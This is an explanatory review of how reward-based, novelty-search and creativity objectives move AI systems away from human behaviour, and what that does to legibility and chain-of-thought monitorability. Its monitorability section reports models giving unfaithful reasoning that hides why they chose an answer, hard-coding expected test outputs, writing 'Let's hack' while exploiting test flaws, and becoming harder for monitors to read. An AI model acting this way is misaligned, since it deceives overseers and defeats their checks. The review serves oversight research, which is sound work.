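# Training objectives that move AI away from human data, and their effect on legibility

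## Human data as a starting point, and what it means for behaviour to be legible

Most current AI systems learn first by imitation and later by reward. In the first stage, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of human text or in the records of many human games. In the second stage, the network acts, a training program scores the result, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Imitation ties a system to what people do. Because reward depends only on what the score measures, some scores allow or even encourage behaviour that no person has shown. How far a system has moved from human behaviour is a separate question from whether people can still read, predict and oversee it.

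### From imitation to reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on human text raises the probability of the token the human writer used. After enough text, these probabilities approximate the habits of the people who wrote it. This learned distribution is the human prior. A network trained on records of human Go games learns a human prior over moves in the same way.

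The human prior is also the system's first policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action or word in each situation. Reinforcement learning then changes that policy. The model writes many answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to good scores more probable.

In one careful comparison, most of the prior survived reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) gave a base model and its reinforcement-learned versions the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. Under one training recipe, more than 83% of positions barely changed, even though the recipe had no KL penalty (a term that subtracts reward as the policy moves away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model). Under a more conservative recipe, the figure was above 98%. The few positions that did change had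 a large effect on accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the base model's text progressively recovered the accuracy gains, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction brought the trained model down to the base model's level. At those positions, training had mostly re-ranked tokens that were already among the base model's candidates.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates target answers, moved far more positions than reinforcement learning did. So a large distance from the starting model is not by itself evidence that reward caused it. The main results come from a 32-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics, and a much longer training run could move more positions.

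### Two ways to measure the distance

The standard measure is KL divergence. Write P for the new policy's probabilities and Q for the reference model's. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, logarithms to base 2 give bits, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose only two words are possible, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.368 nats (about 0.53 bits). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the direction matters. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the divergence in both directions, each weighted by the model that wrote the text, and averages over tokens.

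KL divergence with the policy as its first argument penalizes new usage much more than lost usage. A policy that never uses "no" is only 0.693 nats from a reference model that gives "no" half its probability, while a policy that gives half its probability to a word the reference model would use once in a thousand times is 2.76 nats away.

Log-probability under a human language model is a simpler measure. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model of ordinary human text gives each word in a message. The closer the total is to zero, the more the message resembles what people write. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used this measure on a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one. A speaker that had only learned to caption pictures scored −8.63. Training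 such a speaker purely on the listener's success lowered the score to −442 and reduced its messages to strings of one repeated word. With a KL penalty added to that training, the score was −11.75.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) connects the two measures by showing that KL divergence equals the average negative log-probability of the policy's words under the reference model, minus the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its choices). In the yes-or-no example, that is 0.693 − 0.325, again 0.368. Because log-probability leaves out the entropy, a system can score very well by repeating a few common phrases. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports a mild case. A translation system underused frequent words when trained on the task reward alone, but overused them when a language-model score was added to the reward.

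Neither number measures how well people understand a message. In the picture game, among the speakers that wrote their own captions, the one that people understood best scored −10.02, further from ordinary text than the plain captioner's −8.63. People picked the right picture 86% of the time with this speaker and 78% of the time with the captioner, because the speaker had learned to choose more informative descriptions. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted another speaker to captions that people had written, so every message was good English, but human listeners still succeeded less often (88%) than the artificial listener that had trained alongside it (96%).

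### Three kinds of objective

Creativity objectives reward a system for producing work that differs from human work. For example, a picture scores higher when it passes as art but doesn't fit any style people have already named. To do this, the system needs a good model of the human work it is meant to differ from.

Novelty search keeps an archive of behaviours the system has already produced and rewards new ones for being unlike them. Human behaviour is not part of the formula, so the search can move towards human-like behaviour or away from it.

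The remaining objectives reward only success. Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, self-play rewards winning a game, and training agents to communicate rewards a message that gets the right response from the listener. Any distance from human behaviour is a by-product, and its size depends on whether human habits help with the task. Habits that help tend to survive, as they did in the Qwen team's mathematics experiments, but the reward does not favour keeping the others. Adding a KL penalty changes this, because the model is then also penalised for moving away from its starting model.

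### Legible, faithful, monitorable

For language models, the argument is mainly about the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. People want three different qualities from it. Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow the text and interpret it correctly. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can identify specified properties of the system's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it can observe.

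UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, bases monitorability on actions, outputs and any other available evidence, as well as reasoning text. Monitorability is also the easiest of the three to measure. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% and passes 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

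Each property can fail while the others hold. For example, a user adds to a physics question that a professor favours answer B. The model switches to B because of the remark, then writes a clean derivation that never mentions the professor. Anyone can follow the text, and a monitor that compares the model's answers with and without the remark will detect the switch, but the derivation gives a false account of why the model chose B.

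Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Their monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, and it remained unknown whether the chain of thought was faithful.

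Shorthand can accurately record a model's reasoning and still be hard for people to read. A model sorting out a timetable might write "T3 clash, swp T5, rechk ok", with each fragment standing for a step it actually took. A second language model may expand this easily while the person who asked cannot follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by scoring legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A text in the wrong language can get the lowest mark for legibility and full marks for coverage if an expert who translated it would find every step.

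A readable text can also omit what a monitor needs. For example, a coding agent might write in plain English that it will fix a failing test and rerun the suite, then do both, without mentioning that its fix hard-codes the expected output. Each sentence is accurate, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss the cheat. When Emmons and colleagues deleted important steps from good reasoning texts, coverage scores dropped while the remaining text often stayed highly legible.

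This last example is borderline, because Li and colleagues also count an incomplete trace as a failure of faithfulness. Their study of security analysis is a clearer case, because the monitor had all the relevant information. An open reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, examined code for vulnerabilities. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its internal activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something that drove the answer. A jury of three language models then received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. It gave exactly the right grade to 42% of the analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%.

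In one error, the jury accepted the model's claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. A human audit and an independent expert both rejected the claim, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

These properties depend on the reader as well as the text. Emmons and colleagues define the reader as someone with the same language abilities as the user who asked the question, so DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, loses marks when it slips into Chinese while answering an English question, even though a bilingual reader could follow it. By this standard, five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and nearly 100% for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. Those scores cover only hard problems that the models had solved correctly, and the grader was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimating what a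 person could follow.

Emmons and colleagues treat readability to a human as a lower bound on what monitors in general could use. That is a reasonable default, but it can't be assumed. In the security study, people were better readers than the jury. Two human labellers with the same inputs agreed moderately with each other (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15.

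### Why overseers rely on human-like text

OpenAI's researchers report in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a system's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The fullest case for this practice is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

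Their argument has two steps, the first of which concerns architecture. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result reached in a high layer can return to a lower one only by becoming a written token, which the model then takes in as input. Any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory.

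The first step guarantees only that the text contains useful information. A model could in principle use "apple" to mean "subtract". The second step is the human prior. Models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, and by default they keep doing so when they reason. If training gradually removes that habit, the text will still contain the reasoning, but people may no longer be able to read it.

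Korbak and colleagues add a weaker reason, which is that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. This reasoning can also be candid. Outcome-only reinforcement learning doesn't score it directly, so it may contain things that training discourages in the final answer. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

The same paper warns that this is fragile. Earlier methods trained models almost entirely on data that people had written or judged. Outcome-only reinforcement learning doesn't tie reasoning to such data, so scaling it up could make reasoning drift away from legible English. Other threats don't depend on moving away from human data. If developers reward reasoning for looking safe or staying short, it may keep its human style but reflect the real computation less well. Training on final answers can put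 similar pressure on the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. New architectures could also carry out long reasoning in internal states instead of words. The paper asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train models and whether to release them. It recommends reading chains of thought only as an addition to other safety methods, partly because some harmful acts need little reasoning.

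By late 2026, tests of new models supported the warning. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from the UK institute's pre-release testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

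Moving away from human data only partly explains why a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains, as admittedly imperfect proxies for monitorability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase that control. But reasoning without text improved as base models got better at predicting their training text. A model that predicts human text better may therefore need to write out its reasoning for fewer problems, even if everything it does write stays readable.

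## Novelty search: rewarding behaviour for being unlike what came before

Novelty search rewards a system only for behaving differently from earlier versions of itself. Lehman and Stanley proposed it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) as an answer to deception, which occurs when a score for progress leads away from the solution. Their fuller account, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap. To escape, you first have to push them together, which a score based on the distance between your fingers will never reward.

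### How the algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the high-scoring ones with small random changes, and discards the low-scoring ones. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot. The usual score, called fitness, measures how close the robot gets to its goal. Novelty search replaces fitness with a novelty score and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

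The program first runs a network and records a behaviour description, a list of numbers that describes what the robot did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the two coordinates of where it stopped.

The program then compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

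ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to it, and d is the distance between two descriptions. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and in 2008 used straight-line distance for d.

Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops at (10, 14). Earlier robots stopped at (13, 18), (4, 6), (22, 19) and (40, 54), which are 5, 10, 13 and 50 units away. The three nearest give a score of (5 + 10 + 13)/3, or 9.33, and the fourth has no effect.

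A behaviour enters the archive if its score is above a threshold, which started at 3.0 in the maze experiments. The program raised the threshold when too many behaviours were getting in and lowered it when none were. The robot in the example gets in. If a second robot stops at the same spot, its nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so its score is (0 + 5 + 10)/3, or 5, which is still high enough. A third robot at that spot scores (0 + 0 + 5)/3, or 1.67, and stays out. Because the same behaviour scores lower each time it recurs, the search has to move on to different behaviours.

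Finally, the highest-scoring networks reproduce. Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary method called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. As a result, simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends that ran close to the goal. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls, four that showed the direction of the goal, and 400 time steps to get there. Fitness was 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal scored well. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

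| | Novelty search | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average trials needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress toward the goal worked no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze so that a fitness score would mislead the search, so the result applies only to deceptive problems. It shows that an algorithm that fails when rewarded for progress toward the goal can succeed, with the same settings, when rewarded for novelty instead.

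Under both methods, a typical successful robot behaved in an ordinary way, driving straight through the maze. On the medium maze, novelty search also found smaller networks, averaging 24.6 connections against 66.7 for fitness. A smaller network is usually easier to inspect, though Lehman and Stanley did not test whether people could understand either kind.

### New compared with what?

Novelty search can arrive at human-like behaviour by itself, because its score measures distance from the archive and not from human data. Lehman and Stanley's second test used a simulated two-legged robot. Researchers who evolve walking robots often build in knowledge of walking, for example by forcing the left and right legs to mirror each other, but Lehman and Stanley left all of that out. Under a novelty score, a robot earns a reward for falling over in a new way, until it has used up the easy ways to fall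 and has to stay upright to do anything new. The robots that novelty search produced walked significantly further than those selected for distance. Walking emerged without any human example because gravity and the robot's body left few other ways to get somewhere new.

People still influence novelty search through the behaviour description, which *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes as hand-designed from prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats this as a serious weakness, since the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on what the practitioner believes. For example, if the description records only where a robot stops, two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as identical. Adding the route to the description makes them count as different, and the search starts collecting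 routes.

In the hard maze, the choice of behaviour description mattered less than one might expect. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, making each description 400 numbers long, performance did not drop significantly. They also tried cruder descriptions by laying a grid over the maze and recording only the square where the robot stopped. With the worst grid, four squares by four, the search took about three times as many trials as with the original description but still did far better than fitness-based search.

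Novelty search performed much worse when it used the fitness value to describe a robot's behaviour, solving the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The fitness value treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as the same, even if they are in opposite parts of the maze. So a description can safely leave out a lot of detail, provided that it distinguishes behaviours that lead to different places.

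*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that an excessively detailed description of behaviour can send the search into regions unrelated to the task. Lehman and Stanley attribute their own good result to the fact that NEAT reaches simple behaviours first, while aimless wandering usually takes a more complicated network. A method that starts with large networks would lack that protection.

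### Where the search ends up

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argue that, over time, novelty search comes to behave like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because most randomly chosen networks do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall. Nobody can directly pick a random behaviour and get a network that produces it, but novelty search approximates this by favouring behaviours unlike those that are already common.

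*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) found that novelty search explores unevenly when its distance measure fits the local shape of the behaviour space badly, although a large enough archive can compensate by letting the search backtrack. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues showed that the search also favours individuals whose behaviour changes a lot when they mutate, because their offspring reach new parts of the behaviour space and so score well.

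Uniform coverage is inefficient when useful behaviours are rare. If they fill 1% of the space, a uniform search uses about 1% of its effort on them. Lehman and Stanley saw this effect when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then drive out into empty space, where each slightly different heading led to a new stopping point and earned a reward. Novelty search solved the open maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the walls were up, and fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100. The wandering robots' behaviour was easy to follow but pointless, and an archive with thousands of such entries takes a long time to read.

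### Minimal criteria and MAP-Elites

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed one response, which is to set a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. In the open maze, the criterion could be that the robot stops inside the original boundary. Any candidate that stopped outside would then score zero, however new its behaviour was. But if no candidate in the first population meets the criterion, they all score zero and selection is random, so the criterion has to be easy enough for at least one of them to pass.

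MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, restores selection for performance. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides each into ranges to make a grid. The program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates a copy, tests it, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new candidate there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two performs better. Candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a fast, ordinary robot doesn't displace a slow, unusual one.

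A finished grid is readable because a person named the axes. Antoine Cully and colleagues made one for a six-legged robot, using the share of time each foot spent on the ground as the axes. To see how the robot could walk without its left front foot, a person can look up the cells where that foot's share is zero and watch the gaits stored there. The grid also covers combinations that seem impossible. In the cell where no foot ever touched the ground, the researchers found a robot that had flipped over and was walking on its elbows. A fitness search would probably have discarded that gait, or returned it without showing how it related to the others.

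The grid makes only behaviour legible, and only along the chosen axes. It doesn't show how each network produces its behaviour, and two robots in neighbouring cells may differ in some important way that nobody measured. The grid's legibility also depends on the axes having meanings. Some later methods, including the one in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, learn the behaviour space instead of having a person design it. That saves work and removes some of the designer's bias, but the learned axes have no predefined meaning.

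### Asking a model what people find interesting

Criteria and grids work when someone can write down in advance which differences matter, which nobody can do for open-ended tasks. One early solution was to ask people during the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) recruited six users to guide evolution in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. But people get tired, and a long search may produce millions of candidates.

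Since 2023, researchers have used language and vision-language models as substitutes. OMNI, by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, selects training tasks on which an agent is currently improving, then uses a language model to pick those that are interestingly different from the tasks the agent has mastered. Without the second step, the agent can make steady progress on endless trivial variations. OMNI-EPIC (2024) extends this by using language models to write the code for new simulated environments. Before a task joins the archive, a model compares it with the most similar tasks already there and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.

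ASAL, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2024), has a mode that applies novelty search to artificial life, simulations in which simple rules can produce lifelike patterns. A model trained on images and their captions turns each picture of a simulation into a list of numbers. ASAL then searches for simulations that keep producing pictures whose numbers are unlike those of earlier pictures. Novelty is therefore measured with a description of behaviour learned from human data.

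All three put a human prior back into the objective. Something now counts as new if people who write text and caption pictures would be likely to notice the difference. That should help legibility, because what the search keeps is more likely to be something a person can name. However, the judge may miss something valuable that has no counterpart in human data, and it may rate as meaningful something that means nothing to a person.

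*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test. Earle and colleagues recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish the results and continue from each other's work, and over the years abstract blobs turned into butterflies, skulls and cars. Earle and colleagues replaced the visitors with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran 2,000 sessions per experiment. They also tried giving the model a different personality each session, drawn from 1,000 written by another model.

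| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual spread | Spread of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The first measure is how well the archive covers 1,824 common objects. The others are how spread out the pictures are and how spread out the captions are that a model wrote for them.

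In the standard set-up, the model's archive was hardly more varied than one made by random choice. It published dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone and kept returning to the same parents. Even when the researchers filled the population with more diverse pictures, the model still clearly favoured one picture. People made bigger changes from one picture to the next. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

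With 1,000 personalities, the spread of meanings slightly exceeded the human figure. But 10–20% of that archive consisted of dense, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret and that were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs that make a model detect something that isn't there. These patterns appeared even though the objective included a human prior. The novelty measurement could also miss problems, because the captions it relied on came from the same model that had chosen the pictures.

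Stronger models may do better, but in this study the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more narrowly on perfecting a few images.

### The Picbreeder networks

The most striking evidence that an open-ended search can produce readable systems also comes from the original, human-guided Picbreeder. This evidence concerns the network's internals, not the legibility of its behaviour or text.

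Each Picbreeder image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Colouring each pixel by how active any one neuron inside the network is there produces an image of what that neuron computes.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the network behind a Picbreeder image of a skull and rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The two networks' final pictures are practically identical.

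In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull don't become symmetrical until the output.

Kumar and colleagues changed the weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations,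 perhaps in large language models too.

The Picbreeder skull shows that moving away from a fixed target does not necessarily make networks harder to interpret. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding novelty makes networks cleaner, because Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways at once.

Most importantly, Picbreeder's visitors selected the images they liked, and nobody computed a novelty score. As Kumar and colleagues point out, people like symmetry and other regularities. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and later images inherited it. Nothing in an automatic novelty search would have favoured the symmetrical ancestor. The choice of target also favours Picbreeder, because the target image was by construction one that a tidy network of this kind could draw.

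Another difference is that Picbreeder used NEAT, so its networks started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. They cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks without human guidance, using Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters, but Picbreeder both lacked a target and relied on human taste, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

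Part of the gap comes from how the networks are wired. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised the remaining weights and trained it by gradient descent. With the right settings, many of its neurons became symmetrical. They got a similar result by training a dense network and repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on every image, while three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size scored zero. The approach worked only within a narrow range of depths, and gradient descent never reached the original Picbreeder solution.

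Lehman and Stanley have since co-authored *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shows that gradient descent can do better without open-ended search. The method trains a second network alongside the main one, which tries to compress each neuron's activity pattern into a couple of numbers and then rebuild it. The main network is penalised for patterns the second can't rebuild, which pushes it towards regular ones. Successful networks trained this way on a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetrical neurons than ordinary networks did. The method did not work from every random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

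The penalty also helped a small language-model-style network learn division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock). The fastest version got at least 99% of unseen problems right after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. So in these small cases, networks developed more regular internals without novelty or human selection, and the regularity sped up learning.

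It is unknown whether any of this holds for large models. Sheppard and colleagues also warn that a network that looks messy may contain a jumble of shortcuts or a good solution in a form that people don't recognise. Researchers do not yet understand good internal structure well enough to tell which.

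## Creativity objectives: rewarding work that does not fit known categories

Most creativity objectives combine a reward for being different with a reward for being good. Whether people can follow the resulting work depends on whether the first reward requires a new idea or only new wording, and on whether the judge of quality looks at the whole work.

### The Creative Adversarial Network

*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Creative Adversarial Network, an early and clear example of training for creativity. It modifies the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real pictures in a training set. The generator is never shown the real pictures. It learns only from how the discriminator classifies its own pictures, which over time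 come to resemble the training set. A standard GAN does not reward the generator for making anything new.

Elgammal and colleagues trained the discriminator to name a painting's style as well as to recognise art, using about 75,000 paintings in 25 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The generator then receives two signals about each picture, and does best when the discriminator gives the picture a high probability of being real art and spreads its style probabilities evenly.

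The second signal is the style-ambiguity loss, which the generator tries to make as small as possible:

L = −Σ [(1/K) × log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) × log(1 − pₖ)]

K is the number of styles, pₖ is the probability that the discriminator gives to style k, and the sum runs over all styles. The loss is smallest when every pₖ equals 1/K. With two styles, an even split gives a loss of 1.39, a 0.9 to 0.1 split gives 2.41, and a 0.999 to 0.001 split gives 6.91. The loss grows without limit as the discriminator becomes certain, so a picture that it is nearly sure is Cubist gives the generator a high loss.

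On its own, this signal would reward any picture that the discriminator couldn't assign to a style, including visual noise. The art signal prevents that by penalising pictures that don't resemble paintings, but alone it would produce ordinary imitation. Together, the two signals push the generator towards pictures that look like art but belong to no named style. Elgammal and colleagues took this idea from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who argued that artists must keep changing their work because audiences get used to it, but change it as little as they can because audiences dislike what is too strange.

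The researchers also trained a version without the ambiguity loss, whose discriminator still learned the styles. It produced distorted but recognisable portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. The full system produced no recognisable figures, and many of its pictures looked abstract. Rewarding ambiguity of style therefore seems to have removed the subject matter too, although two ordinary GANs trained on the same paintings also failed to produce recognisable figures.

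### What the viewers' ratings measured

Elgammal and colleagues compared 125 of the system's pictures with the output of ordinary GANs and with two sets of 25 human paintings, one by Abstract Expressionists and one from the 2016 Art Basel fair. They chose human work without clear figures so that a recognisable subject wouldn't reveal that a person had made the picture. Eighteen online participants took the first survey and 21 took the third. The paper gives no total for the second, but each picture received ten responses in all three.

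| | Attributed to an artist, survey 1 | Attributed to an artist, survey 2 | Ambiguity (1–5), survey 2 | "Communicating with me" (1–5), survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% | 3.54 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% | 3.37 | – |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.17 | 2.4 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.79 | 2.1 |

The second survey used a sharper GAN and asked several other questions before asking who made the picture. In a fourth test, art history students compared pictures from the full system with pictures from the version without the ambiguity loss. They judged the full system's picture more novel 59% of the time and more appealing 60% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many students took part.

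None of these surveys tested legibility. Viewers can take an abstract picture for an artist's work without knowing what it means, and nobody asked them what a picture showed or checked whether two people read it the same way. Nobody asked which style a picture was in either, so we don't know whether the pictures were hard for people to classify by style, as they were for the discriminator. The system's pictures got the highest rating for ambiguity. They scored higher than the human paintings for communication, but still below the midpoint of the scale.

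### When a language model keeps giving the same answer

Researchers usually apply creativity objectives to language models because the models repeat themselves. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023 and printed five of its replies, all recommending the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars.

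NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. A model answers each one ten times, and a classifier groups the answers. Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as new. The number of groups is the model's diversity score.

A second score, utility, also accounts for quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count for less. Repeated answers score zero. Suppose a model gives three answers, worth 8, 8 and 6 out of 10, and the second repeats the first. The weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which add up to 2.44, so the utility is (8 + 0 + 3.84)/2.44, or 4.85. If the second answer had been new, the utility would have been 7.48.

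Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, all from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 3.20. But the small Llama's utility was only 2.81, because many of its varied answers were poor. Three leading models rarely varied their answers unprompted, but they roughly matched the diversity of the eight people when the researchers left earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

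The classifier is only roughly accurate. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, and on 71% according to its appendix.

### Learning more from people's unusual answers

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed a standard training method called direct preference optimization. The standard method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference model. Ismayilzada and colleagues multiply each pair's contribution by a weight:

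w = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

The preferred answer gets four scores from 0 to 1, and the researcher sets the λ values to choose how much each score matters. If only surprise has a nonzero λ, a pair whose preferred answer scores 0.9 for surprise counts nine times as much as one whose preferred answer scores 0.1.

Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how much the range of meaning among the answer's words differs from that of the preferred answers as a whole. The formula takes the absolute difference, so an unusually narrow range counts as novel too. Surprise is how improbable the answer is under a separate language model. Quality is the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

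A reward for surprise alone would favour gibberish. The surprise reward in this method is unlikely to do so, because it only changes how much the model learns from each existing answer. People wrote those answers in psychological tests of creativity, and human raters judged each preferred answer more creative than the one it was paired with.

The results were odd but readable. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all completed "At a sleepover we..." with building a fort out of pillows or blankets. A small Llama model trained for surprise completed it with "operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland".

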